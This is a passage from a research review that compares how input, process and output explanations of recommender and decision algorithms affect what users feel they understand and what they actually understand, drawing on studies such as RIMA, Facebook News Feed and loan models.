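| A chatbot that states the limits and adds a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the full chatbot also did better on questions that their explanation could answer, so they hadn't just learned to say "cannot tell" more often. But they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those who only got a note, and some of the improvement may come from the extra practice. No group in the online experiment got a second explanation without a statement of limits, so the evidence that a second explanation isn't enough by itself comes from the nine interviews.

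All three explanations in this study concerned a single applicant's score. A designer who offers one explanation per scope can still leave people without the answer they need, because each scope includes several questions that are easy to confuse.

### Putting the most relevant sentence first

If people pay most attention to the beginning of an explanation, the order of its sentences matters too. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) tested this by changing only the order. The 122 participants first wrote how they understood four offers, such as a phone plan and a meal-kit service. A program estimated how prominently each person's answers featured six kinds of information, including price, access and availability. It then ordered the six sentences of each new explanation by prominence, so somebody who had written mainly about prices would read about the price first.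 It also identified the two kinds of information each person most often mentioned together and put their sentences next to each other, though this changed only 28 of the 122 orders.

Each participant read four recommendations for leisure activities, each arranged in a different kind of order. After the text disappeared, they said whether they would accept the recommendation and answered two factual or practical questions about it.

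| Order based on | Correct answers | Would accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant's own earlier answers | 86.5% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's answers | 66.0% | 41.0% |
| The average of all other participants | 63.9% | 45.9% |
| A language model's use of the participant's own profile | 73.0% | 45.9% |

The personal order clearly improved people's answers, while the differences in acceptance were small enough to be due to chance (p = .795). This is encouraging for anyone who wants explanations to inform people without persuading them, though a study of this size could have missed a modest effect on acceptance. The questions tested what people understood and remembered about the activity, not their understanding of how the recommender worked, so we don't know whether the same method would help people understand a user model or a scoring formula.

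### Do people ask, and do they know what to ask?

The weak point of this approach is that it relies on people asking. In the film experiment by Shmaryahu and colleagues, people rarely opened explanations behind a button. Most participants in the RIMA study said they would open the "How" explanation at least once, but not often, and people may open it even less when no researcher is watching.

In the Explanation Navigator logs, people who used one of the two chatbots asked 11.4 or 12.1 questions on average. Ten of these were compulsory, so participants asked only one or two more than they had to. Of all the questions, 77.5% went beyond the explanation on the screen, which suggests that people who have to ask will want more than one explanation can offer. The logs provide little evidence of how often people would ask on their own.

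Choosing a question can also be difficult. One Laksa user complained that there were too many questions and she didn't know which would help her. Another worked through the menu from top to bottom. Several asked "how to" and compared the answer with their inputs by hand, when "why not" would have given them the difference directly. Another user grew tired of asking and felt she was learning less with each answer. Lim and Dey had already simplified the explanations before the study, and afterwards they recommended showing much less at first and adding detail on demand.

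People also don't ask about problems they don't suspect. *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2024) compared presenting an automated hiring system's training data as a continuous story and as a list of questions to open. According to *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, a summary of the study on Anik's website, people with the list made more specific criticisms and felt more in control, but they investigated only what they already suspected and missed other problems.

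Designers therefore can't leave the choice of scope entirely to users. Many people will see only what the screen shows by default, which in RIMA is an input explanation and a short output explanation. If the news service copied this design, a reader who had never thought about popularity would have no reason to press "How?" and discover its 30% weight. The service would have to mention popularity without being asked, for example by adding "and because many other readers opened it" to the reason for recommending B.

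## Which scope makes people feel informed

If most people read only the default explanation, designers need to know which scope it should have. Several research teams have tried to find out by showing people different explanations and having them rate each one. Participants typically rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agree that an explanation helps them understand what the recommendations are based on. These ratings measure perceived transparency rather than actual understanding.

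### Input and output explanations in RIMA

The most direct comparison comes from Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2021), in *Input or Output*. They used RIMA, the system that infers researchers' interests from their publications and tweets, and had it explain both the interests and the recommended tweets at three levels of detail. For the interests, these were the source, the passages and the extraction algorithm. The explanations of the tweets worked as follows:

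- The basic level marked each tweet with the colour of the matching interest, highlighted the matching word and gave a similarity score.
- The intermediate level was a heatmap, a grid with the tweet's keywords along one side and the user's interests along the other. The colour of each cell showed how similar the two were.
- The advanced level was a flow chart that used an example to show how the algorithm compares a tweet with a person's interests.

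Thirty-six people completed the study, and the researchers excluded five for inattentive answers. The remaining 31 had an average age of 32, and each had published at least one scientific paper. They looked for tweets that suited them, examined all six explanations and rated each one on the seven aims in Tintarev and Masthoff's list. The table gives the average ratings, out of 7 for satisfaction and out of 5 for the other aims.

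| Aim | Input, basic | Input, intermediate | Input, advanced | Output, basic | Output, intermediate | Output, advanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 3.97 | 3.74 | 4.10 | 3.74 | 4.16 | 3.87 |
| Scrutability | 3.29 | 3.03 | 3.06 | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.10 |
| Trust | 3.52 | 3.43 | 3.67 | 3.44 | 3.72 | 3.66 |
| Effectiveness | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.39 |
| Efficiency | 3.52 | 3.32 | 3.10 | 3.94 | 3.84 | 3.13 |
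| Persuasiveness | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 3.71 | 3.61 |
| Satisfaction | 5.29 | 4.97 | 5.26 | 5.35 | 5.55 | 4.97 |

Input and output explanations received almost identical ratings for transparency (p = .934). The averages imply that the 93 ratings for each scope added up to 366 points for input and 365 for output. This doesn't prove that scope makes no difference, because a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true average difference could be up to about a quarter of a point in either direction.

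The effect of more detail on transparency ratings depended on the scope (p = .023). People rated the intermediate level the most transparent of the three output explanations but the least transparent of the three input explanations. Guesmi and colleagues suggest that seeing the exact passages added little once people knew an interest came from their publications, but that people learned from the heatmap that RIMA matches interests with keywords. Trust followed the same pattern (p = .035).

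Participants rated output explanations as more effective than input explanations, with averages of 3.81 and 3.44 (p = .033). The whole gap came from the basic and intermediate levels. At the advanced level, input explanations scored 0.09 points higher. Participants rated whether an explanation helped them determine how well the recommendations matched their interests, which gives an explanation attached to a tweet an obvious advantage. The questionnaire didn't measure whether they then chose better tweets.

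Input explanation did not score significantly higher on scrutability (p = .196), and its average was slightly lower, even though it shows people the profile they may need to correct. Several participants said the heatmap had helped them find the errors behind unwanted tweets. This makes sense, because an odd tweet gives people a reason to look for an error, and the heatmap shows which interest led to the tweet.

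The clearest result was that people rated more detailed explanations as less efficient. The average efficiency rating fell from 3.73 for the basic explanations to 3.58 for the intermediate and 3.11 for the advanced ones (p = .002). This is the only result that would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The researchers ran 21 tests, three for each aim, so they could expect about one false positive at the usual 5% threshold. They found no significant effects on persuasiveness or satisfaction.

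Factors other than scope may explain some of the differences. Participants couldn't fully read the flow chart for the tweets because its example values were too small, whereas the one for the interests was legible. The explanations of the interests may have been rated less effective because they were on a separate page from the tweets. Fourteen of the 31 participants were also dissatisfied with the recommendations. On average, participants gave only 2.81 out of 5 to the statement that the system knew their interests very well, so they may have given an accurate explanation a lower rating because the profile it described was wrong.

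The advanced level changed the scope as well as the detail, as in the later 14-person test of RIMA, because its flow chart for the tweets explains the process. Perceived transparency fell from 4.16 for the heatmap to 3.87 for the flow chart, but this could be due to the extra detail, the change of scope or the tiny print.

### "Why" and "how" explanations

Two years later, the group compared output and process explanations more directly. For *Justification vs. Transparency* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2023), they interviewed 12 people about a version of RIMA that recommends scientific papers. The "Why" explanation linked a paper's keywords to the user's interests, and the "How" explanation was a flow chart of the algorithm. Unlike the 2021 flow charts, this one used the person's own data.

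The two explanations differed mainly in scope. Although the title suggests a contrast between a plausible reason and the real mechanism, the "Why" explanation also showed similarity scores that RIMA had computed, so neither explanation was made up.

Half of the participants were master's students, and the rest had at least a master's degree. They watched two short videos, worked through set tasks while thinking aloud, and then answered questions such as which explanation gave them a better sense of transparency. Most chose "How" because it showed them the inner workings, and most also said it made them trust the system more. For each question, two people preferred "Why", mainly because they found the flow chart too technical.

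Participants answered differently when asked about satisfaction and usefulness. All 12 were satisfied with "Why" and found it useful, while only eight were clearly satisfied with "How". Most said that "Why" was enough to decide whether a paper was relevant and that they would open "How" only occasionally.

People's backgrounds seemed to matter. One participant said that, as an engineer, they found the system more transparent if they knew how it calculated the scores. Another asked, "What does a chemical engineer have to do with this flow chart?"

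Guesmi and colleagues recommend showing "Why" by default and "How" on demand, and choosing "Why" if there is room for only one. This is sensible advice for a service that wants to help people decide quickly, but 12 interviews can't establish how common each preference is. The interface also showed "Why" first, with the button for "How" inside that display, so participants judged the flow chart as an addition to an explanation they had already seen. We don't know how transparent they would have found it on its own.

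Asking people to choose between the "How" and "Why" explanations may also have exaggerated the difference. When asked about each separately, ten participants said that "How" had a good effect on transparency, and nine said the same of "Why".

### Three kinds of text about the same films

Manderlier and colleagues avoided direct comparisons because asking people to compare explanations suggests that some must be better than others. In their film study, 440 students and staff at a French-speaking university in Belgium rated ten films each. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups, and 326 came back to judge three recommendations each, which gave 978 evaluations.

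One group saw only the recommended film and its synopsis. The other groups also saw an explanation of up to two sentences. A language model wrote these explanations from the recommender's internal factors (the five user types), the person's viewing history, or both.

The median rating was 4 out of 5 in every group for every statement, including the statement that the explanation helped people understand broadly how the recommendation system works. But the prompts had kept the workings of the recommender out of all the texts, and in the history group they ruled out any mention of an algorithm. So in at least half of the ratings of that statement in each group, people credited the text with explaining something it had left out.

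The table shows where the three groups with explanations differed. The p-values are for the comparison of all three groups.

| What people rated | p | Significant differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding why the film was recommended | .041 | History above internal factors |
| Understanding how the system works | .027 | History above internal factors |
| Being able to make an informed decision | .001 | Both sources below each single source |
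| Being able to tell whether they would like the film | .008 | Both sources below history |
| Being more likely to watch the film | .208 | None |
| Trusting the system more | .078 | None |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | .001 | Both sources below each single source |

Every statistically significant difference was small or negligible. The evidence may also be weaker than the p-values indicate, because each person judged three films and ratings from the same person tend to be similar.

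The history texts may have scored highest on transparency partly because readers misunderstood the system. A reader who concluded from such a text that the system works by finding similar films would be wrong, and might have rated the explanation highly because of that mistake.

People's comments help explain the scores. Some found the texts based on internal factors more interesting than the synopsis, but many called them vague or said they could have been about any film or any person. People who got the history texts liked seeing films they knew, but complained that the reasons were shallow and that the same titles kept coming up. The repetition was hard to avoid because the system had only ten ratings per person. With both kinds of text, several people couldn't see how the recommended film related to the ones it was compared to.

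This last result isn't an argument against combining scopes, because all three texts were output explanations. Each gave reasons for a single film, and the combined version had to fit two kinds of reason into two sentences. A service that offers a short reason first and a flow chart on request avoids this problem.

People who read an explanation mostly agreed that it made them more likely to watch the film, but their opinion of the films was no higher than that of people who had read only the synopsis (p = .643). Wanting to watch a film isn't quite the same as liking the look of it, but the result is a reason to be careful with people's own reports of how an explanation affected them. The study has no such comparison for transparency, because people who had seen no explanation couldn't rate one.

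Ratings can also vary widely within a single scope. *User Perception of Recommendation Explanation* found this for films, and so did *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024). In the 2024 study, people were most satisfied with, and most trusted, explanations that compared an item with things they had consumed, but the explanations they perceived as transparent were those about an item's content. The Belgian participants instead gave higher transparency ratings to comparisons with films they had liked. A study that tests only one explanation per scope can't show whether people are reacting to the scope or to the particular explanation.

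### Explaining Facebook's News Feed

All these participants knew they were looking at recommendations, but social media users often don't. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a study in which more than half of 40 participants were unaware that an algorithm selected the posts in their Facebook News Feed. *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) cites earlier research by Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray, which found that people's understanding of the feed was limited to what they had picked up from repeated use.

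Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, ran an online experiment that compared different ways of explaining the News Feed algorithm and asked participants about their beliefs and judgments. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) describes the experiment as crowdsourced, so its participants were probably more varied than the researchers who tested RIMA.

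Every explanation made people more aware of how the feed works. They also helped people determine whether the feed was biased and whether they could control what they saw. They were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct and its behaviour sensible and consistent.

No one scope raises awareness more than the others. Someone who thinks she sees everything her friends post will learn something from a single sentence about the existence of an algorithm. Judging a particular result is harder, because she would need to know which other posts the feed could have shown her and what assumptions about her interests it used, and a general account of the algorithm includes neither. *The Ranking Effect* similarly describes the explanations in early News Feed research as having limited benefits, partly because they were too generic or had too little to do with the individual user.

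The complaints about vague film explanations fit this view, and so does the high transparency rating for RIMA's heatmap, which used people's own interests. But personal data isn't always necessary. The explanation of how RIMA extracts interests used a generic example and still received the second-highest transparency rating in the 2021 experiment, 4.10.

When people see an explanation probably matters too. The Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) wanted short, non-technical explanations, most of all when a recommendation was unfamiliar or didn't match their expectations. In the RIMA and film studies, people rated explanations because a researcher had asked them to, whether or not anything had puzzled them. Someone whose feed has suddenly filled with posts about a subject she dislikes might welcome a flow chart that seems tedious in a study like these.

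### The sample and design a full comparison would need

Ratings are the right evidence for whether an explanation feels too long, since only users can judge that, and the RIMA ratings are fairly clear for the advanced level. It is much less clear which scope makes people feel best informed, because none of these four studies compared separate input, process and output explanations in the same system.

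The 2021 experiment gives an idea of how many people such a comparison would take. Its transparency ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, which is a measure of how much people's answers varied. Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points at the usual 5% threshold, and that each person sees only one version. The standard formula then gives:

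people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.85² / 0.2² ≈ 283

If everyone rates every explanation, as in the 2021 experiment, about 100 people are enough, because the researchers can compare ratings from the same person. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would require about 400. But this design brings back the problem that people who see several explanations expect some to be better.

A good compromise would be eight groups, one for every combination of input, process and output explanations, including a group with none. Half of the participants would get each type of explanation and half would not, so about 570 people could be enough to detect an average effect of 0.2 points for each scope. To find out whether, for example, a process explanation helps more when people can also see their profile, researchers would need about four times as many participants to detect a difference of the same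 size.

The group without explanations would need a statement it can respond to, such as "I understand what these recommendations are based on." All explanations should be readable, use the person's own data and appear next to the recommendations. Each scope should have at least two designs, so that one bad chart doesn't determine the result. The researchers should also include some poor recommendations to see which explanations people value when a recommendation is wrong for them.

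Even if run perfectly, this experiment would measure only how informed people feel, so it should also include questions with right answers. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* (2026), for instance, people predict which post a feed algorithm will rank higher. The two measures sometimes agree. *What Did I Say Again?* (2024) cites an art recommender that improved both perceived and actual understanding by showing people its criteria. But explanations do not always improve actual understanding. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), none of the three types of explanation made people better at predicting the system's output, and one made them worse.

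## Which scope gives people an accurate picture of the system

To find out which scope gives people an accurate mental model, researchers have to test them with questions that have right answers. Most studies that used such tests involved small systems, but their results contradict people's own reports of their understanding often enough to matter.

### Four ways to test a mental model

The simplest way to test whether people have an accurate picture of a system is to ask them to predict what it will do with a case, such as a loan application or a pair of posts. The share of correct predictions means little unless we know how many people would get right by guessing. For example, someone guessing which of two posts the system ranks higher will be right half the time.

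What-if questions are about how a change would affect the result. Researchers can offer a list of changes and ask which would help most, or they can let participants make a change themselves and then check whether it flips the system's result. The second is harder because participants have to work backwards from the result they want.

Participants can also describe the mechanism in their own words. Kulesza and colleagues used this method for the music recommender in their 2013 study:

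mental model score = correct statements − incorrect statements, converted to a scale from 0 to 10

Asking people to describe the system catches false beliefs that a prediction test may miss, but people who understand more than they can put into words will score too low.

The test closest to everyday use is repair, in which the participant has to correct a mistake the system made. The AuPair study came close by asking participants which action would bring up more artists like the Beatles.

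If the explanation stays on the screen while people answer questions, the test partly measures how well they can look things up. If it disappears first, as in the study by Munduku and Negre, the test also measures short-term memory. Some tests measure people's mental models less directly. *Conversational Explanations* (2025), for instance, tests whether people can pick the most accurate of three models, which someone could do without being able to predict what any of them will do next.

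### What happens if the reader deletes privacy

The news service can serve as a small test. Suppose the reader with the profile (0.8, 0.6, 0) deletes her interest in privacy. This leaves (0, 0.6, 0), and the service rescales the list to (0, 1, 0) so that her remaining interest counts in full. The new scores are:

- A: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62
- B: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- C: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

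B drops from first place to last, and A now leads. The table shows how much of this she could predict after reading one of the explanations, if she could also see every article's topics and popularity.

| Explanation | What she can predict |
| --- | --- |
| Input: her interests | A first, then C, then B, based on topics alone |
| Process: 70% match, 30% popularity | B gets 0.27, but either A or C could lead |
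| Short output: "because you like privacy" | B loses points, but not how many |
| Long output: 0.56 for privacy, 0.27 for popularity | B falls to 0.27, but not whether another article beats it |
| Input and process | All three scores, if she knows about the rescaling |

With only the input explanation, she predicts the whole order correctly without knowing that popularity affects the score. A second question that raised C's popularity from 0.5 to 0.7 would show that she doesn't know this. C would score 0.63 and rank first, but she would still predict A. A good test therefore needs questions that people with a wrong mental model will answer incorrectly.

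She can't choose between A and C from the process explanation alone because she doesn't know which interests remain. If her only other interest were robotics, C would win by 0.71 to 0.06.

An explanation that covers both the input and the process can still mislead her if it leaves out the rescaling. She would then calculate with (0, 0.6, 0), get 0.396 for A and 0.402 for C, and wrongly expect C to lead.

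### What people believe when nobody explains the system

We need to know what people work out without explanations to judge what explanations add. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users chosen to roughly match the US population. Twenty-five of them didn't know the News Feed left anything out. They thought they had missed posts by scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

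The researchers then used a tool called FeedVis to show participants all their friends' posts next to those that had appeared in their feeds. Some participants had drawn false conclusions about their friends from the missing posts. Seven had assumed certain friends didn't post, and others had thought a friend had left Facebook or was deliberately hiding posts from them.

Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference to whether people knew about the filtering, but how actively they used the site did. Those who knew visited Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with seven times for the others. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. With 40 people and no random assignment, the study can't show that active use causes awareness, but it does show that people can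 look at an algorithm's results every day without realising the algorithm exists.

FeedVis showed people what their feed had left out without explaining why, and this was enough to correct their beliefs about their friends and change their behavior. Of the 30 people who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 21 had started trying to influence what they saw, for example by choosing their likes more carefully. The study didn't test whether their new theories about the algorithm were right.

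People who know that an algorithm is at work can sometimes work out its rule. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no explanation of how it worked. Participants practised predicting which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher and learned after each answer whether they were right. They then made more predictions without feedback.

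The researchers expected people to succeed only if an algorithm's concept was available (it comes to mind easily), compact (people can think of it as a single idea) and aligned (people and the algorithm apply it in the same way). People were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, compared with 54% for the other 20.

Technical complexity mattered much less. People could predict a neural network that ranked posts by toxicity, because they recognise toxic posts themselves. They did badly with an algorithm that counted words such as "I" and "my", because few thought of that rule. On this theory, the news service's formula would be hard to discover from the list alone, because it combines topic and popularity, which don't form a single idea. A process explanation would be most useful in such cases, and almost unnecessary for a feed that shows the newest posts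 first.

The experiment also shows why a prediction test isn't enough to measure understanding. Only 133 participants described the algorithm correctly or almost correctly, yet many more predicted its output well. About 8% of participants got at least 80% of the answers right but gave a description that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. None of these algorithms used personal data, so the results don't show whether people can guess what a system has inferred about them.

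### Four mixes of soundness and completeness

In a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, 17 participants aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, each listened to up to eight recommended songs. They had a set of explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked them why the system had chosen it.

All participants had a sheet about the current song, a sheet about the artists their "neighbours" listened to, and a full list of the song features the system could use. The rest depended on their group:

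| Group | Model on the song sheet | Neighbours shown | Certainty | Process overview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound and complete | The real 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound but incomplete | The real 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | One tree with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The sound version for a Nirvana song, for example, showed that 93 of the 100 trees had predicted the participant would like it, and displayed four of those trees in detail.

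Three of the four highest scores, including the best, 8.4 out of 10, went to people with the sound and complete explanations. They were also the only participants who correctly described how the system selected songs. Most of the medium group scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to do best because its explanations seemed informative without being too long.

Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People in the two complete groups named more of the features that the system used (5.5 on average, against 4.3) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3). People whose explanations were sound but incomplete, with the real trees but no overview, had some of the worst mental models, and one of them said she was still trying to grasp the song sheet. The real trees also took attention away from the overview of the process. Participants who had both looked at the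 overview only about half as often as those who had it with the simplified tree.

People rarely used the process overview, a flow chart titled "How it all works together". But half of those who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. The song sheet may have drawn more attention because it was about a concrete example and changed with every song, while the overview stayed the same.

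Every participant at some point assumed the system used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had the full list of features. One woman read the list several times and then asked whether the computer took the lyrics into account. A list of what a system uses evidently doesn't stop people from assuming it uses more, so an explanation may also have to name the obvious things the system ignores.

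This study is the best direct evidence that people need an explanation of the process as well as the reasons for each result, but it is very small. The sound and complete group had only four members. If the explanations had made no difference, one of the four groups would still have taken at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time. Completeness also covered several things, so we can't tell how much the overview and the extra neighbours each contributed to the benefit. The study doesn't test input explanation, because nobody saw a description of their own tastes.

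### An algorithm for university admissions

Cheng, Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019). They trained a linear model on 100 invented applicants to a master's program. The model multiplied each of 15 attributes, such as test scores and grades, by a weight, added up the results and converted the total into one of four decisions, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

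Four groups of participants explored this model, each with a different interface. The white-box versions showed in a bar chart how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, and the black-box versions showed only the attributes and the decision. In the interactive versions, people could change any attribute and watch the decision update, while in the static versions they could only browse a fixed set of applicants. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

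All participants then answered 12 questions. They had to predict decisions, choose the change that would help an applicant most, and say what would happen if an "unnamed attribute" increased. The researchers had hidden the names of three attributes because people would guess that higher grades help even without understanding the algorithm. The table gives averages, calculated from the published regression results, for the 199 people included in the analysis.

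| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (of 7) | Minutes | Trust (of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of attributes | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.8 | 4.46 |
| Black box, static | 5.18 | 4.98 | 5.9 | 4.48 |
| White box, static | 5.97 | 5.00 | 7.5 | 4.70 |
| Black box, interactive | 6.94 | 5.34 | 10.0 | 4.70 |
| White box, interactive | 7.50 | 5.39 | 11.9 | 4.51 |

Both interactive versions and the static white box did significantly better than the list. The paper's text reports the same result for the static black box, but its table shows no significant difference. Trust was about the same in all five groups. Some participants said they understood the algorithm but still didn't want a machine to make such a decision.

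Interactivity mattered more than the bar chart. Averaged over the pairs in the table, people answered about 1.6 more questions correctly when they could change the attributes and about 0.7 more when they could see the chart. The paper reports larger effects, about two questions for interactivity and one for the chart, but its figures match what you would get by counting the control group together with the static black box. By a rough calculation, the chart's effect is barely statistically significant.

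People who saw the chart understood the algorithm better but didn't feel that they did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was. People who were more familiar with computers rated their understanding higher but scored no better.

The chart is an output explanation taken directly from the formula. It covers one applicant at a time, but because the formula is additive, people can learn the weights by comparing several charts. The interactive black box never shows the formula, so people have to infer it from their own experiments. Both approaches worked to some extent, but even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong and took two and a half times as long as the control group.

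### When reasons for single results add up to a rule

An older experiment found more evidence for output explanations. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of how a simple system classified its inputs, with different kinds of explanation, and then tested their understanding. "Why" explanations improved understanding and trust. "Why not" explanations also helped, though less. "How to" explanations, which belong to process scope, and "what if" explanations showed no comparable benefit.

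That may still be consistent with the case for process explanation, because the system used a decision tree. Each result is explained by a path through the tree, and the same path applies to every other case that meets its conditions. Each "why" explanation therefore gives people part of the rule, and after a few examples they may have most of it.

A more complex model doesn't allow this. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) used a forest of 100 decision trees to estimate how likely people were to default on a loan. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table. Shading showed how much each entry had raised or lowered the estimate compared with the average default rate of 32%. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's estimate by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load new requests and invent their own.

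For each applicant, these contributions add up exactly to the prediction. But the forest combines features, so the same number of dependents can matter a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another. People who tried to generalise from the table often drew wrong conclusions. Some assumed that if two dependents lower the risk, more must lower it further, and called the AI "illogical" when this didn't hold. Another participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, overlooking that gender also contributed.

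On average, the 40 supervised participants answered 2.85 of eight test questions correctly, and the 107 online participants answered 2.66. Six of the questions had five possible answers and two had three, so random guessing would average about 1.87 correct answers (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). Both groups therefore scored less than one question above chance, although their wrong answers were closer to the truth than guesses would have been. The study didn't test a group without explanations, so we don't know how much people could have learned from the predictions alone.

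### The illusion of understanding

Chromik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people noticed how little they had understood. People tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex thing until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil first showed this in 2002 in experiments with everyday devices and natural phenomena. One likely cause is that people mistake being able to name a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. A table that labels and shades each feature could easily lead to this mistake.

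Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several points:

| After… | Supervised | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| describing the AI's behaviour in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants more confident, and they stayed that way after writing a description and taking the test. Seeing their results then left them less confident than they had been before reading any explanation. The supervised participants became less confident as soon as they had to describe the AI in writing, a task they spent almost 11 minutes on, compared with seven for the online participants. Asking people to explain the system back may therefore correct their confidence, but only if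 they make an effort.

Language models' explanations of their own answers can have the same effect. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. Among 28 participants, reading the model's explanation raised confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

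Hong and Roth also had two language models take the test in place of people. The explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for users could therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps real people.

### Predicting a result is easier than changing it

Explaining the whole model avoids generalising from single cases, but people still have to understand and remember the explanation. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested two formats for explaining whole neural networks that sorted wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility. One format listed a weight for each attribute, like the news service's 70% and 30%. The other was a small decision tree of if-then rules. Both were simplified versions of the networks and agreed with them on 90% of test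 cases.

The 340 participants first predicted 40 results and then tried to change 40 others by adjusting one attribute, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. The labels were only "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about wine or mushrooms didn't help.

People who could see the rules predicted 78.7% of the mushroom results correctly, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. Without the rules in view, their accuracy fell to 63.9%. For wine, the weights were easier to remember, and people predicting from memory were correct 72.3% of the time with the weights and 63.9% with the rules. Rawshan and colleagues think the weights suited the wine data because its attributes had simpler, more linear effects. Guessing would have given 50%.

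Changing a result was harder than predicting one. For wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of cases with the weights and 26.8% with the rules. They had to find where the network's answer changes, and a simplified explanation can put this point in the wrong place. A person who can predict the next result may still not know how to get a different one, which matters if explanations are meant to let users steer a system.

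These figures cover only people who understood the basics, because the researchers excluded the 300 who failed a short comprehension check, almost half of everyone who took it. The study also had no group without explanations. But it shows that two explanations of the same scope can differ by more than 10 percentage points, so tests need several designs per scope, as rating studies do.

### Which scope teaches what

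The evidence favours explaining the process, or letting people discover it through their own experiments, if they need to predict results they haven't seen. The AuPair tutorial, the overview in the 2013 study and the interactive admissions model all support this. The advantage should be largest when the system mixes several factors or combines them differently from case to case. For a simple decision tree, explaining the reasons for a few results may work just as well, and people may not need an explanation of a feed based on one familiar idea.

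Output explanation is the natural choice for understanding one particular result, but it gives people narrower knowledge than they think. In the loan study, people readily applied a true statement about one case to others where it was false.

Input explanation has hardly been tested. The deletion example shows that people need input explanation to apply a general rule to themselves. But the admissions and loan studies gave participants other people's data, and the music study didn't describe participants' own tastes to them. None of the participants had to find an error in their own profile and predict what correcting it would do.

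Repair is the least studied skill. The wine and mushroom results suggest that it will be harder than prediction, and the Laksa study showed that tracing a single mistake can require explanations of several scopes.

The age of these studies matters less than the size of the systems they explained. People can remember a rule as well now as they could in 2009, but a tree with a few branches or a formula with 15 attributes is a poor model of a large feed. Eslami and colleagues cite a figure of nearly 100,000 factors for Facebook's News Feed around 2015. No process explanation that people would read could cover them all, so the results from small systems are probably the best that such explanations can achieve.

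### An experiment that tests all three scopes

No published experiment seems to have tested all three scopes and their combinations on the same system. The film study by Manderlier and colleagues comes fairly close in design, but participants only rated their own understanding and weren't tested on it.

This comparison could use the same eight groups as a full comparison of ratings, with a test added. The main difficulty is keeping the level of detail equal. The news service's formula fits into one sentence, while its full explanation of a profile could fill pages. Researchers could give every explanation the same number of facts and check that people take about equally long to read them. Combined explanations would still contain more facts, so another group could get extra facts within a single scope to show whether the benefit comes from the combination or just from the extra information.

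The test should include all four kinds of question. Some questions should require only one scope, such as which interests the system has stored, and others a combination, such as which item will be first on the list after a deletion. Participants should work with their own profiles, some of which contain a planted error for them to find and correct. They should answer the questions once with the explanation in view and again a week later without it.

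Cheng's results imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about two questions out of 12. By the same formula as for the ratings, a study would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of half a question from each scope. It would need about 2,000 to test whether combining two scopes raises scores by more than the sum of their separate effects, which may be why nobody has tried it.

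## Whether an explanation must match what the system computes

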